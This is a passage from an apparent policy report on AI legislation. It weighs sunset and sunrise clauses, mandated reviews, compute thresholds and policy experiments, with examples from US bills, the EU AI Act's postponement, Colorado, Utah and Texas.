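If the probability of a decision, r, is below 1 and is the same with or without a sunset clause, the permanent rule does better. A sunset clause is therefore worth having only if its deadline makes a decision more likely. If the legislature would otherwise never revisit the rule, the deadline has to produce a decision at least 48% of the time. If there would already be a 10% chance of a decision without the deadline, the deadline has to raise it to at least 53%.

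These figures are for a rule that is more likely to be good than bad. If it is more likely to be bad, it should end when legislators do nothing, so the sunset clause does better. This supports early expiry dates for powers that legislators grant reluctantly, and later dates or none for protections they expect to need. The example leaves out the time and money spent on the review and on preparing for an expiry that may never happen.

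### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

The June draft would have limited preemption to three years. Its federal transparency and audit duties for frontier developers would also have expired after three years unless Congress reauthorised them, as ArentFox Schiff points out. Its whistleblower protections had no expiry date, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

It was sensible to have preemption and the federal duties expire together. If Congress had done nothing, the federal rules would have lapsed and companies would have faced state rules again, because preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. Companies that wanted to avoid different rules in each state would have had a reason to support renewal, and so would people who wanted to keep the federal audits.

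Three years was probably too short, though. Large developers would have had a year to publish their safety frameworks, so the duty to have one would have applied for only two years. If the twice-yearly audits had begun when that duty did, Congress would have had at most about four audits of each company to judge by, and fewer if it voted before the deadline.

The FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July did not keep this arrangement. The summary from Trahan's office describes nine sections and mentions no expiry date for the duties or the preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that without a sunset the preemption meant "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws".

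The July bill did put expiry dates on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted a model for 45 days with a provisional order or 90 days with a final one, and could have renewed a final order only after a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Expiry dates on orders make officials justify a restriction again to extend it, without the risk that the whole law lapses.

Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Neither that version nor its two main rivals would preempt stronger state laws, so an expiry date on preemption would matter much less than it did in June.

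ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would expire in full nine years after enactment unless Congress reauthorised it. The law would provide for setting safety standards, checking that developers meet them, and collecting reports on how far developers have automated their own research. In the law's later years, reviewers would assess at staggered times how well each of these three functions was working, and GAO would review each one before the law expired. Congress could then correct one function without waiting for the deadline.

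ARI's plan also gives some protection if Congress lets the federal law expire, because stronger state laws would still be in force. States could keep those laws while the federal law was in effect, since complying with it would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty was at least as protective.

AI can change a lot in nine years. Nine years before December 2026, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six months old. ARI therefore wants the regulator to update the standards in regular cycles, and would forbid it to lower the margin of safety set in an earlier cycle. That ban fits poorly with the sunset clause, because a standard the regulator could never weaken would disappear if Congress missed one vote. ARI also calls the government's testing capacity permanent, though under its plan the legal basis for that capacity would last only nine years.

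Utah's AI Policy Act, which created the state's AI office and required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. In March 2025 the legislature moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027. In the same session it narrowed the disclosure duty, so that most businesses have to tell customers they are dealing with AI only if customers clearly ask.

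Utah's legislators used the renewal to revise the law as well as extend it, as supporters of sunset clauses hope. But the law had been in force for only about ten months, so they can't have had much evidence of its effects, and the first deadline mainly ensured that they returned to the subject.

| Measure | What expires | When | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Preemption, and frontier transparency and audit duties | After three years | Federal duties end and states can regulate AI development again |
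| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Individual emergency orders | After 45 or 90 days | Duties and preemption continue |
| ARI's plan | The whole federal regime | After nine years | Stronger state laws remain |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | The act | 1 May 2025, later moved to 1 July 2027 | The act lapses |

### State agencies on a timetable

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by Common Cause, a citizens' lobby. Under the law, licensing boards and similar agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature voted to continue them. By the early 1980s about 35 states had sunset laws. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended them, often because reviewing agencies took a lot of work and led to few closures.

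Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and has the best-known programme. About 130 agencies come up for review, usually every 12 years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public oversees around 30 staff, who study each agency and publish recommendations before the legislature votes. By the commission's own count, the process had abolished about 40 agencies, merged about 50 more into other bodies, and saved around $1 billion by the early 2020s. The legislature kept the great majority of the agencies it reviewed, usually with changes.

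If most agencies are useful, even a perfect review would renew most of them, so a high renewal rate does not by itself show that the reviews are a formality. Whether the agencies that closed deserved to close is better evidence. Texas created a Residential Construction Commission in 2003 to handle disputes between homeowners and builders, and homeowners complained that it served the builders. In 2008 the sunset staff concluded that it did more harm than good and recommended closing it, and the legislature did so the next year. An agency that its industry likes has few powerful opponents, so repeal would have been much less likely without a deadline.

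An AI regulator would be harder to review. The Texas staff can compare a licensing board with similar boards in other states, and can count its complaints, fees and delays. A federal regulator of frontier AI would have few equivalents, and its most important results would be disasters that did not happen. Reviewers could still check whether it found dangerous capabilities before release, how quickly companies corrected them, and what the work cost. They would need those records from the regulator's first day, which is a reason to write the review criteria into the original law.

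### Surveillance powers and routine renewal

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set expiry dates on 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates, which it then extended repeatedly. One of those two was Section 215, which let the government obtain business records for intelligence investigations.

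From 2006 the NSA secretly relied on Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended the section in 2010 and 2011 without publicly debating the programme, and some members later said they had not known about it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked the details. At the next deadline, in June 2015, Congress let the section lapse briefly, then restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The section expired again in March 2020 during a dispute over its renewal, and Congress did not revive it.

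Critics of sunset clauses often argue that legislators renew expiring laws automatically. The history of Section 215 of the Patriot Act partly supports this, since its early renewals were close to automatic. But the same sunset clause led to real reform once members of Congress knew how officials were using the power. Until then, secrecy had kept them from distinguishing a useful power from an abused one.

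A sunset clause in an AI law would be weaker if the administration could withhold the evidence legislators need to decide on renewal. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could not publish its assessments, legislators would have to rely on companies' accounts. Reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would help only if the law gave GAO access to the regulator's confidential findings.

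Some renewals are so minor that they attract almost no attention. Under its *Sunset* section in the U.S. Code, a National Park Service contracting power expires nine years after enactment. The original limit was seven years, but Congress extended it in December 2022 through one section of an enormous spending act. The extension may have been sensible, but few of the members who voted for the act can have thought about it.

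### Lapses that few people wanted

Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after nearly ten years. Its protections for companies lapsed at the end of 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down. Few members objected to the protections, but Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, wanted the renewal to include limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accused of helping to censor online speech.

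The act lapsed for six weeks before a spending law revived it until 30 January 2026. Another spending law, in early February, extended it to 30 September 2026, during the midterm campaign. In June, Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of objections to the cybersecurity agency. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have extended the 2015 act's information-sharing protections by about nine years, through fiscal year 2035, but given the new frontier duties only three years.

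The 2015 act usefully continues to protect companies for information they shared before an expiry, so a lapse does not expose them to lawsuits over what they did while the act was in force. But during the gap, a company that discovered an attack had to decide whether to warn others without the act's protection. The expiry date was meant to make Congress reconsider the law, but renewal came to depend instead on disputes about an agency and a government shutdown.

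The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, under which federal inspectors checked the security of about 3,200 sites that held dangerous chemicals, expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Inspectors lost the power to enforce the standards, so when hackers broke into the federal cybersecurity agency's files on the sites in January 2024, the agency could not require the sites to fix their weaknesses. Two years after the programme expired, Congress had still not restored that power.

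State agencies have come close to similar accidents. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to agree on changes to the board that licenses plumbers, so the board was due to close. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers to keep it open by executive order, citing the need for plumbers after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier. Texas law normally gives an expiring agency a year to wind down, so the state would still have had time to correct the mistake.

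These cases are a serious problem for sunset clauses in federal AI law. In the worked example, a deadline has to produce a decision about half the time to match a moderately promising permanent rule. Sunset clauses may still meet that threshold, because Congress usually acts eventually. But Congress often acts by attaching a short extension to a spending bill, which keeps the law in force without any of the review that was supposed to justify the deadline.

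### Lobbying at each deadline

An expiry date gives leverage to anyone who can block renewal. In 2017 Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, held back a bill to extend five state agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Nobody in the dispute was proposing that Texas stop licensing doctors, but Patrick wanted a special session on a bill to restrict which public toilets transgender people could use. Governor Greg Abbott called the session, and legislators extended the agencies but did not pass the toilet bill.

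Deadlines also create regular work for lobbyists. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for corporate research in 1981, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions let legislators collect political contributions again at each renewal. Companies that benefited from the research credit had to keep paying lobbyists to protect it, and legislators had little reason to make it permanent.

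Frontier developers could easily afford to lobby at every deadline. Groups that want stricter rules have less money, but a deadline can help them attract attention. In the week the June draft appeared, ARI launched an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. A vote on renewing preemption would give such groups an occasion for another campaign, whereas under permanent preemption they would first have to persuade Congress to reopen the subject.

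The effect therefore depends on which provision expires. Companies have to find the votes to renew preemption, while public-interest groups have to find the votes to renew audits, with fewer lobbyists and a harder case to make when no disaster has occurred. The June draft put both renewals into one vote, which was fairer than setting an expiration date for the audits alone.

### Companies that wait, and risks that grow

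A company may delay complying with a law that will soon expire. This works best when compliance is expensive, the rule takes years to come into force, and court challenges can delay it further. The June draft would have made delay risky for large developers, since penalties ran up to $1 million a day. A company that ignored the framework duty for the two years it applied could in theory have owed about $730 million. The company would still have owed its fines after the duty expired, because US law preserves penalties incurred under a temporary statute unless the statute provides otherwise.

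Waiting may be a bigger problem among auditors. Under the June draft, an auditing firm would have had to recruit scarce experts for a market that the law guaranteed for only three years. ARI says no healthy market of this kind exists today, and Carson expects one to take years to set up. An early expiry date could therefore make the audits worse, and legislators might then decide not to renew them because of their poor quality. ARI's nine years would give auditing firms more time to recover what they spent on staff and training.

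The most serious objection to expiring laws for frontier AI is that a protection may lapse just as it becomes more important. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were limited. A law that legislators thought excessive for those models might be badly needed for models built three years later.

Suppose that in the worked example a good rule becomes twice as valuable after year three, yielding 20 a year, while a bad rule still yields −10. A permanent rule is then worth 54, and a rule with a sunset clause is worth 6 + 72q − 24s. If the legislature still renews 30% of bad rules, it must renew at least 77% of good ones for the clause to be worthwhile, up from 53% in the original example. As the risk grows, the legislature has to be more reliable for the same clause to make sense.

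The federal ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons shows how easily a protection can end when its opponents only have to wait for it to expire. Congress passed the ban in 1994 for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that most Americans wanted to keep it, but Congress did not renew it. Researchers disagreed about how much the ban had reduced gun deaths, so letting it expire was not clearly a mistake. But it expired more because passing a bill is difficult than because Congress had weighed that evidence.

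Frazier argues that sunset clauses would prevent outdated rules such as the warning-triangle rule for stopped trucks. This is doubtful, because most trucks still have drivers and legislators would probably have renewed the rule. An expiry date is a crude way to fix one provision that fails in a few cases, and it also puts the useful parts of the law at risk.

Congress could reduce the danger of an accidental lapse by guaranteeing a vote and letting safety duties continue for one more year if the vote does not happen in time. In the original example, an extra year of an unreviewed rule is worth 2 on average, even with a 40% chance that the rule is bad. The extension should happen only once, because a law that the legislature can extend indefinitely by doing nothing is in effect permanent.

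## Laws that wait for readiness, and duties to review

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep a law, because the law lapses if they do nothing. Legislators can also adjust a law without ending it. A sunrise clause delays the law's start until the government meets a stated condition, and a retrospective review assesses how the law has worked. A trigger imposes a duty when a company or model crosses a measured threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training.

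Somebody has to decide whether the condition holds, and drafters also have to settle what happens if nobody does.

| Device | Who usually decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise clause | The regulator or a minister | The law never starts, unless it has a backstop date |
| Retrospective review | The agency that wrote the rule | The rule continues unchanged |
| Computing trigger | The developer, which counts its own operations | The duty applies, but officials may not know |
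| Capability trigger | Whoever tests the model | The duty never applies |

### Frazier's case for sunrise clauses

A sunrise clause needs more than a later start date. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier describes a checklist: whether the agency has staff and money, whether anyone has consulted the companies, and whether those companies understand how to comply.

Frazier's main American example is the California Privacy Protection Agency. Voters created it in 2020 through a ballot measure, which gave it until July 2022 to finish its rules and set enforcement to begin a year later. The agency issued only some of the rules, nine months late, according to a court filing by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024). A trial court then barred it from enforcing any new rule until a year after that rule became final. Frazier thinks California could have avoided this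 by delaying the agency's duties until it had recruited a certain number of technical and operational staff.

The example is weaker than it looks, because an appeal court overturned the order in February 2024, about seven months after the trial court made it, and the statute itself and the state's older privacy rules applied in the meantime. Counting the agency's staff would also have measured the wrong thing, because companies complained about the lack of final rules, and a fully staffed agency can still issue its rules late.

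Requiring the final rules to have been available for a year would have matched the complaint better, but it would have rewarded anyone who could delay them. In February 2025, 18 state legislators sent the agency a letter asking it to redo its AI regulations. The lead signer later confirmed that the chamber of commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025). The agency finished its rules on automated decisions that September, more than three years after the original deadline, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. If the whole privacy law had waited for a complete set of rules, Californians would have gone without its other protections for years.

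Frazier's European example supports him better. He reports that medium-sized businesses spent about $3 million each to comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, while Fortune 500 companies, which are vastly larger, spent $16 million. The EU allowed two years between adopting the law and applying it. Smaller firms evidently needed clearer guidance as well as time. Unlike a start date, a checklist can require such guidance.

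### A regulator that never gets ready

If a law takes effect only once its regulator is ready, a legislature that lacks the votes to repeal the law could block it by refusing to fund the regulator. This is especially easy in the United States, where Congress sets most agencies' budgets every year. If a federal AI law had been written to take effect only once CAISI had a permanent director and $100 million a year, it still would not have taken effect by November 2026.

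Two existing laws impose duties that depend on an agency finishing its rules, though neither contains a readiness checklist. In 2010 Congress required lenders to collect data on loans to small businesses, partly to expose discrimination. The next year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they need not start until it had written the rules. It finished them in 2023, after campaigners sued, and then postponed the compliance date. The 2022 law on reporting hacks of critical infrastructure has stalled in the same way.

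When a law waits for its regulator to be ready, the usual way to limit how long opponents can delay it is a backstop date, on which the law takes effect regardless. But an agency without money will be no better prepared when that date arrives. A backstop also gives companies a reason to want a competent regulator, since they would otherwise face duties without guidance, though they may find it easier to lobby for a later date.

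Congress tried a harsher default in 1984. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline, companies could no longer put the untreated waste in landfills. The industry therefore needed the standards, and the agency issued the last of them in May 1990, when the ban was due. An AI law could similarly bar the release of the most powerful models if the regulator had no testing standards by a set date. But this would punish developers for the government's failure, and it would let an administration that wanted a ban get one by not setting standards.

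Legislators can also delay only the duties that need a regulator, such as licensing and audits. Developers can publish safety frameworks, keep test records and protect whistleblowers before a regulator exists. Delaying only some duties loses less protection than delaying the whole law, and the early records would help the regulator once it opened.

Whoever certifies readiness should not be able to block the law by staying silent. An administration that dislikes a law is a poor judge of whether to start it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be more independent, but it is part of the legislative branch, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to GAO's head. GAO could probably report publicly on readiness, and if officials ignored the report, the law would take effect on the backstop date.

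### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with fixed start dates. Its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. Companies were to rely on technical standards to show compliance, but the standards were late. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

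In November 2025 the European Commission proposed what was in effect a sunrise clause. The Commission would decide when enough standards or guidance existed, and the duties would begin six months later for systems such as hiring software and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. Without that decision in time, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

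The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected the condition and made the two backstop dates the fixed start dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reports that Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, and that its committees argued that waiting for a Commission decision would leave businesses uncertain. Niestadt records that, among business groups, SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to standards, while CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted fixed dates.

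The fixed dates are the same as the backstops, so the Commission's condition could only have made the duties start earlier. Legislators gave up that possibility for certainty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asks the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time", but the duties will start even if those measures are not ready. The dates are still not entirely certain, because companies will have the same grounds for requesting another delay if the standards are late again.

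The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which put them at a disadvantage to companies that had bet on a postponement. If the AI Act had made the deadline conditional in 2024, all of them would have known that the date might move.

The postponement also has permanent effects. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, provided it does not significantly change the design. Each month of delay adds to the number of systems exempt from the new duties. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical, so there was no comparable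 estimate of what the public would lose.

Waiting for standards may also make it harder to write good ones. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that regulators need some of it to learn. A requirement that a system be "robust" becomes clearer when developers and auditors try to apply it and disagree. The argument is theoretical, and they accept that the uncertainty must stay within reasonable bounds. Their argument better supports starting with guidance and light penalties than fully enforcing a law that nobody yet understands.

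### Colorado's postponements

Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but after attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, after xAI sued.

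On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed in November that the start date had not changed and that the state had never implemented the original act.

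The state still has to finish the detailed rules. The attorney general's draft of October 2026 keeps the January date and promises to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general and asks for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Until 2030, the law already requires the attorney general to give companies 60 days to fix a correctable violation before going to court.

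Readiness had little to do with most of the delay in Colorado. The EU postponed duties largely because standards and authorities were late, whereas Coloradans disagreed about what the law should require. The 2024 act gave companies almost 21 months to prepare, and its opponents used that time to campaign for changes; a sunrise clause would have given them more. The replacement has broad support from both parties, so the wait may have produced a more durable law, but people who would have had the 2024 act's stronger protections from February 2026 had none that year.

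A sunrise clause might have drawn more attention to the enforcer's budget. In May 2026, legislative staff estimated that the replacement would require an extra $56,286 and two fifths of a post in its first budget year, and nothing extra in the second (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Anyone certifying that Colorado was ready to supervise automated decisions across its economy would have had to explain those figures.

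### What reviews of old rules have found

US federal agencies already have to review their rules. A 1980 statute, for example, requires them to re-examine within ten years any rule that significantly affects many small businesses. Frazier reports that nine agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. He contrasts this with a later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, in which 90% of the reviews led agencies to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text.

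Both sets of figures come from GAO studies, published in 2007 and 2014. Frazier thinks agencies had become somewhat more serious about the task, but the large apparent improvement may partly reflect how rules were selected for review. The first study found that reviews required by law usually ended without a change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often. The later study covered reviews under plans that Barack Obama had ordered agencies to draw up in 2011. Agencies mostly selected the rules for those plans themselves, and officials naturally selected ones they already expected to change.

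Suppose an agency has 1,000 rules, of which 50 need changing. If it has to review every rule and judges each one correctly, 5% of its reviews will lead to a change. If it reviews only the 50 rules that its staff already suspect, and 45 of those need changing, the rate will be 90%. The rate is higher in the second case even though the agency misses five rules that need changing.

Frazier reasons that if carefully prepared rules need reform as much as 90% of the time, legislators probably get statutes wrong too. That may be true, but the 90% figure can't show it, because it covers only the rules that agencies picked for review. It also counts clarified wording as reform, along with changes of policy.

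Some of the changes were still valuable. Frazier lists examples collected by Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard. The Department of Labor brought its labels for hazardous chemicals into line with the international standard, which it expected to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years. The Environmental Protection Agency stopped applying its oil spill rules to milk tanks on dairy farms, which it had covered because milk contains fat, at an estimated saving of $650 million. These savings are mostly forecasts. The changes also all reduce burdens on business, while a review of an AI rule might equally find the rule too weak.

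Aldy proposes that agencies plan the review when they write the rule. For selected rules with large economic effects, the agency would use the preamble, the explanation it publishes with the rule, to state the result it expects, the data that would show it, and the date when it will reassess the rule. This makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards. It also lets the agency collect data from before the rule takes effect, which it often cannot reconstruct later.

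To test a rule that requires developers to report AI incidents, the agency could count the incidents that outsiders had discovered in the previous year, then predict what share of such incidents developers would report first. If outsiders were still finding most of them after two years, the rule would have failed by that measure, however many reports had arrived. Counting reports alone would be misleading, because the number can rise when companies become more honest as well as when models become more dangerous.

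The results also have to reach someone who can change the rule. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, divide learning under the EU's AI Act into five stages: mapping a legal duty onto a test, carrying out the test, reporting, learning and adapting. They warn that much of what people learn in the early stages is lost unless they record it separately from the proof of compliance. An engineer who finds that a required test measures nothing useful may still file a pass, leaving the regulator with no reason to change the test.

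### When a threshold switches a duty on

A trigger that measures the right thing can avoid imposing duties on models that don't need them. The Federation of American Scientists describes two errors officials can make when deciding whether a model is a covered frontier model. They can designate a model whose capabilities don't warrant it, which takes up the developer's time and costs the government money, or they can fail to designate a dangerous one.

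A capability trigger measures danger most directly, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty applies. The result depends on the tester's skill, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to test thoroughly. Computing power is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. This is why California's SB 53 and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, both use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

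A fixed computing threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when a law passes will take this many after *t* months:

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

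| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the original capability | What a model trained with 10^26 operations would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^27 |

Two years after the law passed, a developer could stay just below the threshold and still build a model as capable as one that would originally have needed eight times the threshold. The halving time is an average over past models and could change, but that would only affect how quickly the threshold goes out of date.

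The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a real example. A common approximation puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters, the values the model learns, multiplied by the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek's V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

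This is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3 with relatively little further training. R1 roughly matched o1, then one of OpenAI's best models, on tests of mathematics and programming.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations doesn't count the computing a model does when it responds, which developers can increase to improve its answers. The threshold also begins to cover ordinary models as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford that much training. Legislators can't correct both errors by moving the threshold. A better design would use computing power to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which models are subject to heavier duties. Officials would also need the power to designate a model below the threshold,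 as the European Commission can for general-purpose models.

### Who may change the definition

Any number in an AI law will need updating, and governments differ in whom they trust to do it.

| Method | Who makes the change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after annual recommendations from a state department | The old definition stays |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The old definition stays until the Commission acts, but its change then takes effect without a vote |
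| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Congress, after a proposal from the Energy Secretary | The old definition stays |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update terms such as "frontier model". Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, praises this regular reassessment and calls the law an outlier for requiring it. But the department can only advise. Even if legislators accepted its first recommendation at once, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at Epoch AI's rate, the computing needed for a given capability would have fallen by almost two thirds. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rule, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). That would probably have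 been quicker, but it would have let one elected official decide which companies the law covered.

A delegated act is a measure that the European Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's computing threshold by delegated act as training becomes more efficient. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and the change takes effect if neither objects. The 2026 amendments also let the Commission use delegated acts to relax certain duties for products covered by other safety laws that protect people equally well, as long as this does not reduce the overall level of protection. Such a limit is useful in any delegated power, because an official who can lower a threshold to cover a dangerous model can usually also raise it to exempt a favoured company.

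Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a new statute, so this method saves almost no time. The bill's penalties start at $1 million a day, so its sponsors had some reason to keep control over who might have to pay them. Congress cannot copy the European method exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber may not veto an executive decision by itself. It could instead let an agency change the threshold by rule, within limits set in the statute, so that a dangerous model would no longer escape the law merely because Congress had failed to vote. Congress would keep its existing power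 to overturn the rule by joint resolution.

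## Testing a rule before making it permanent

An agency that can change a computing threshold still has to work out which threshold is better, and often nobody knows. It could run a policy experiment, applying the new rule to some companies and the old one to others. The American philosopher John Dewey, whom Brennen and Perault quote, wanted governments to treat all policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed", and to revise them as the consequences became clear.

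### What makes a law an experiment

Take a regulator that wants to know whether it should audit AI developers without warning. Its trial would need five things:

- **A question:** do surprise audits find more safety problems than announced ones?
- **A hypothesis that could turn out to be false:** surprise audits find at least 25% more.
- **A comparison:** similar companies face announced audits over the same period.
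- **Data:** auditors count and grade problems in the same way in both groups.
- **A decision rule, fixed in advance:** if the hypothesis holds, all audits become surprise audits, and otherwise the regulator drops the idea.

Frazier's list is similar, but it omits the decision rule and adds repeating the trial where possible. A law can have an expiry date without having any of these features. If every developer has to report incidents for three years and the number of incidents falls, the cause may be the law, better models or luck.

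The most reliable way to compare the two groups is to assign companies to them at random. Companies differ in ways nobody can measure, such as how seriously their managers take a warning. If companies chose their own group, the careful ones might all choose the same one. Random assignment tends to spread careful and careless companies across both groups, and it does this more reliably when there are more companies.

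Some European governments have used a looser form of testing, called experimental laws. Officials use objective criteria to select the people or places the law covers, and the law continues only if an evaluation supports it, according to *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022). The selected group can be compared with everyone else, but the two may have differed before the trial began.

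### Why fifty state laws are not fifty experiments

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote that a "single courageous State" could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country. Opponents of preempting state AI laws often repeat this idea. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

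But states choose their own laws. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) compare evidence of this kind to a drug trial in which the patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. A state that passes a strict law on hiring software may already have strict employment laws and unusually cautious employers. If it later has fewer complaints of discrimination than its neighbours, the new law may not be the cause.

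Frazier describes another problem with state rules on training models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training also changes the model that Texans use, and Texas stops being a useful comparison. Rules on how schools or police forces use AI can have effects within one state only. Frazier concludes that the federal government should control the development of AI and leave its use to the states. But state rules on training could still be good laws even though they make poor experiments.

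States also have reason to let others go first. Listokin (2008) points out in *Learning Through Policy Variation* that a state that tries a risky policy bears all the losses if it fails, while every other state can copy a success without taking that risk. How much states actually copy one another is unclear. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) show in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* that much of the evidence that governments learn from one another could have arisen if each had learned only from its own experience. Gilardi (2010) argues in *Who Learns from What?* that a policy's political effects may interest other governments at least as much as its results, so a governor may copy a law because it won votes.

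Federal agencies have run some of the more rigorous policy experiments, according to Wiseman and Owen (2018). The federal government could also improve the states' experiments. Frazier would offer federal money or technical help only for experiments with clear objectives, open data and an expiry date, and would have NIST collect and compare the results.

### When an uncertain rule is worth trying

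Listokin argues that governments should sometimes try a rule that they expect to be worse than the present one. Suppose the present rule is worth 50 a year. A new rule has a 40% chance of being worth 100 a year and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth 40 a year on average. Over five years the present rule yields 250, and a permanent switch would yield 200 on average. But if the government tries the new rule for a year, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back, the expected total is:

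0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × (0 + 4 × 50) = 320

The trial does better because it limits a bad result to one year but lets a good one last five. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, makes a similar case for pilot regulation in the EU, where small trials can give quick feedback and limit the harm from failure.

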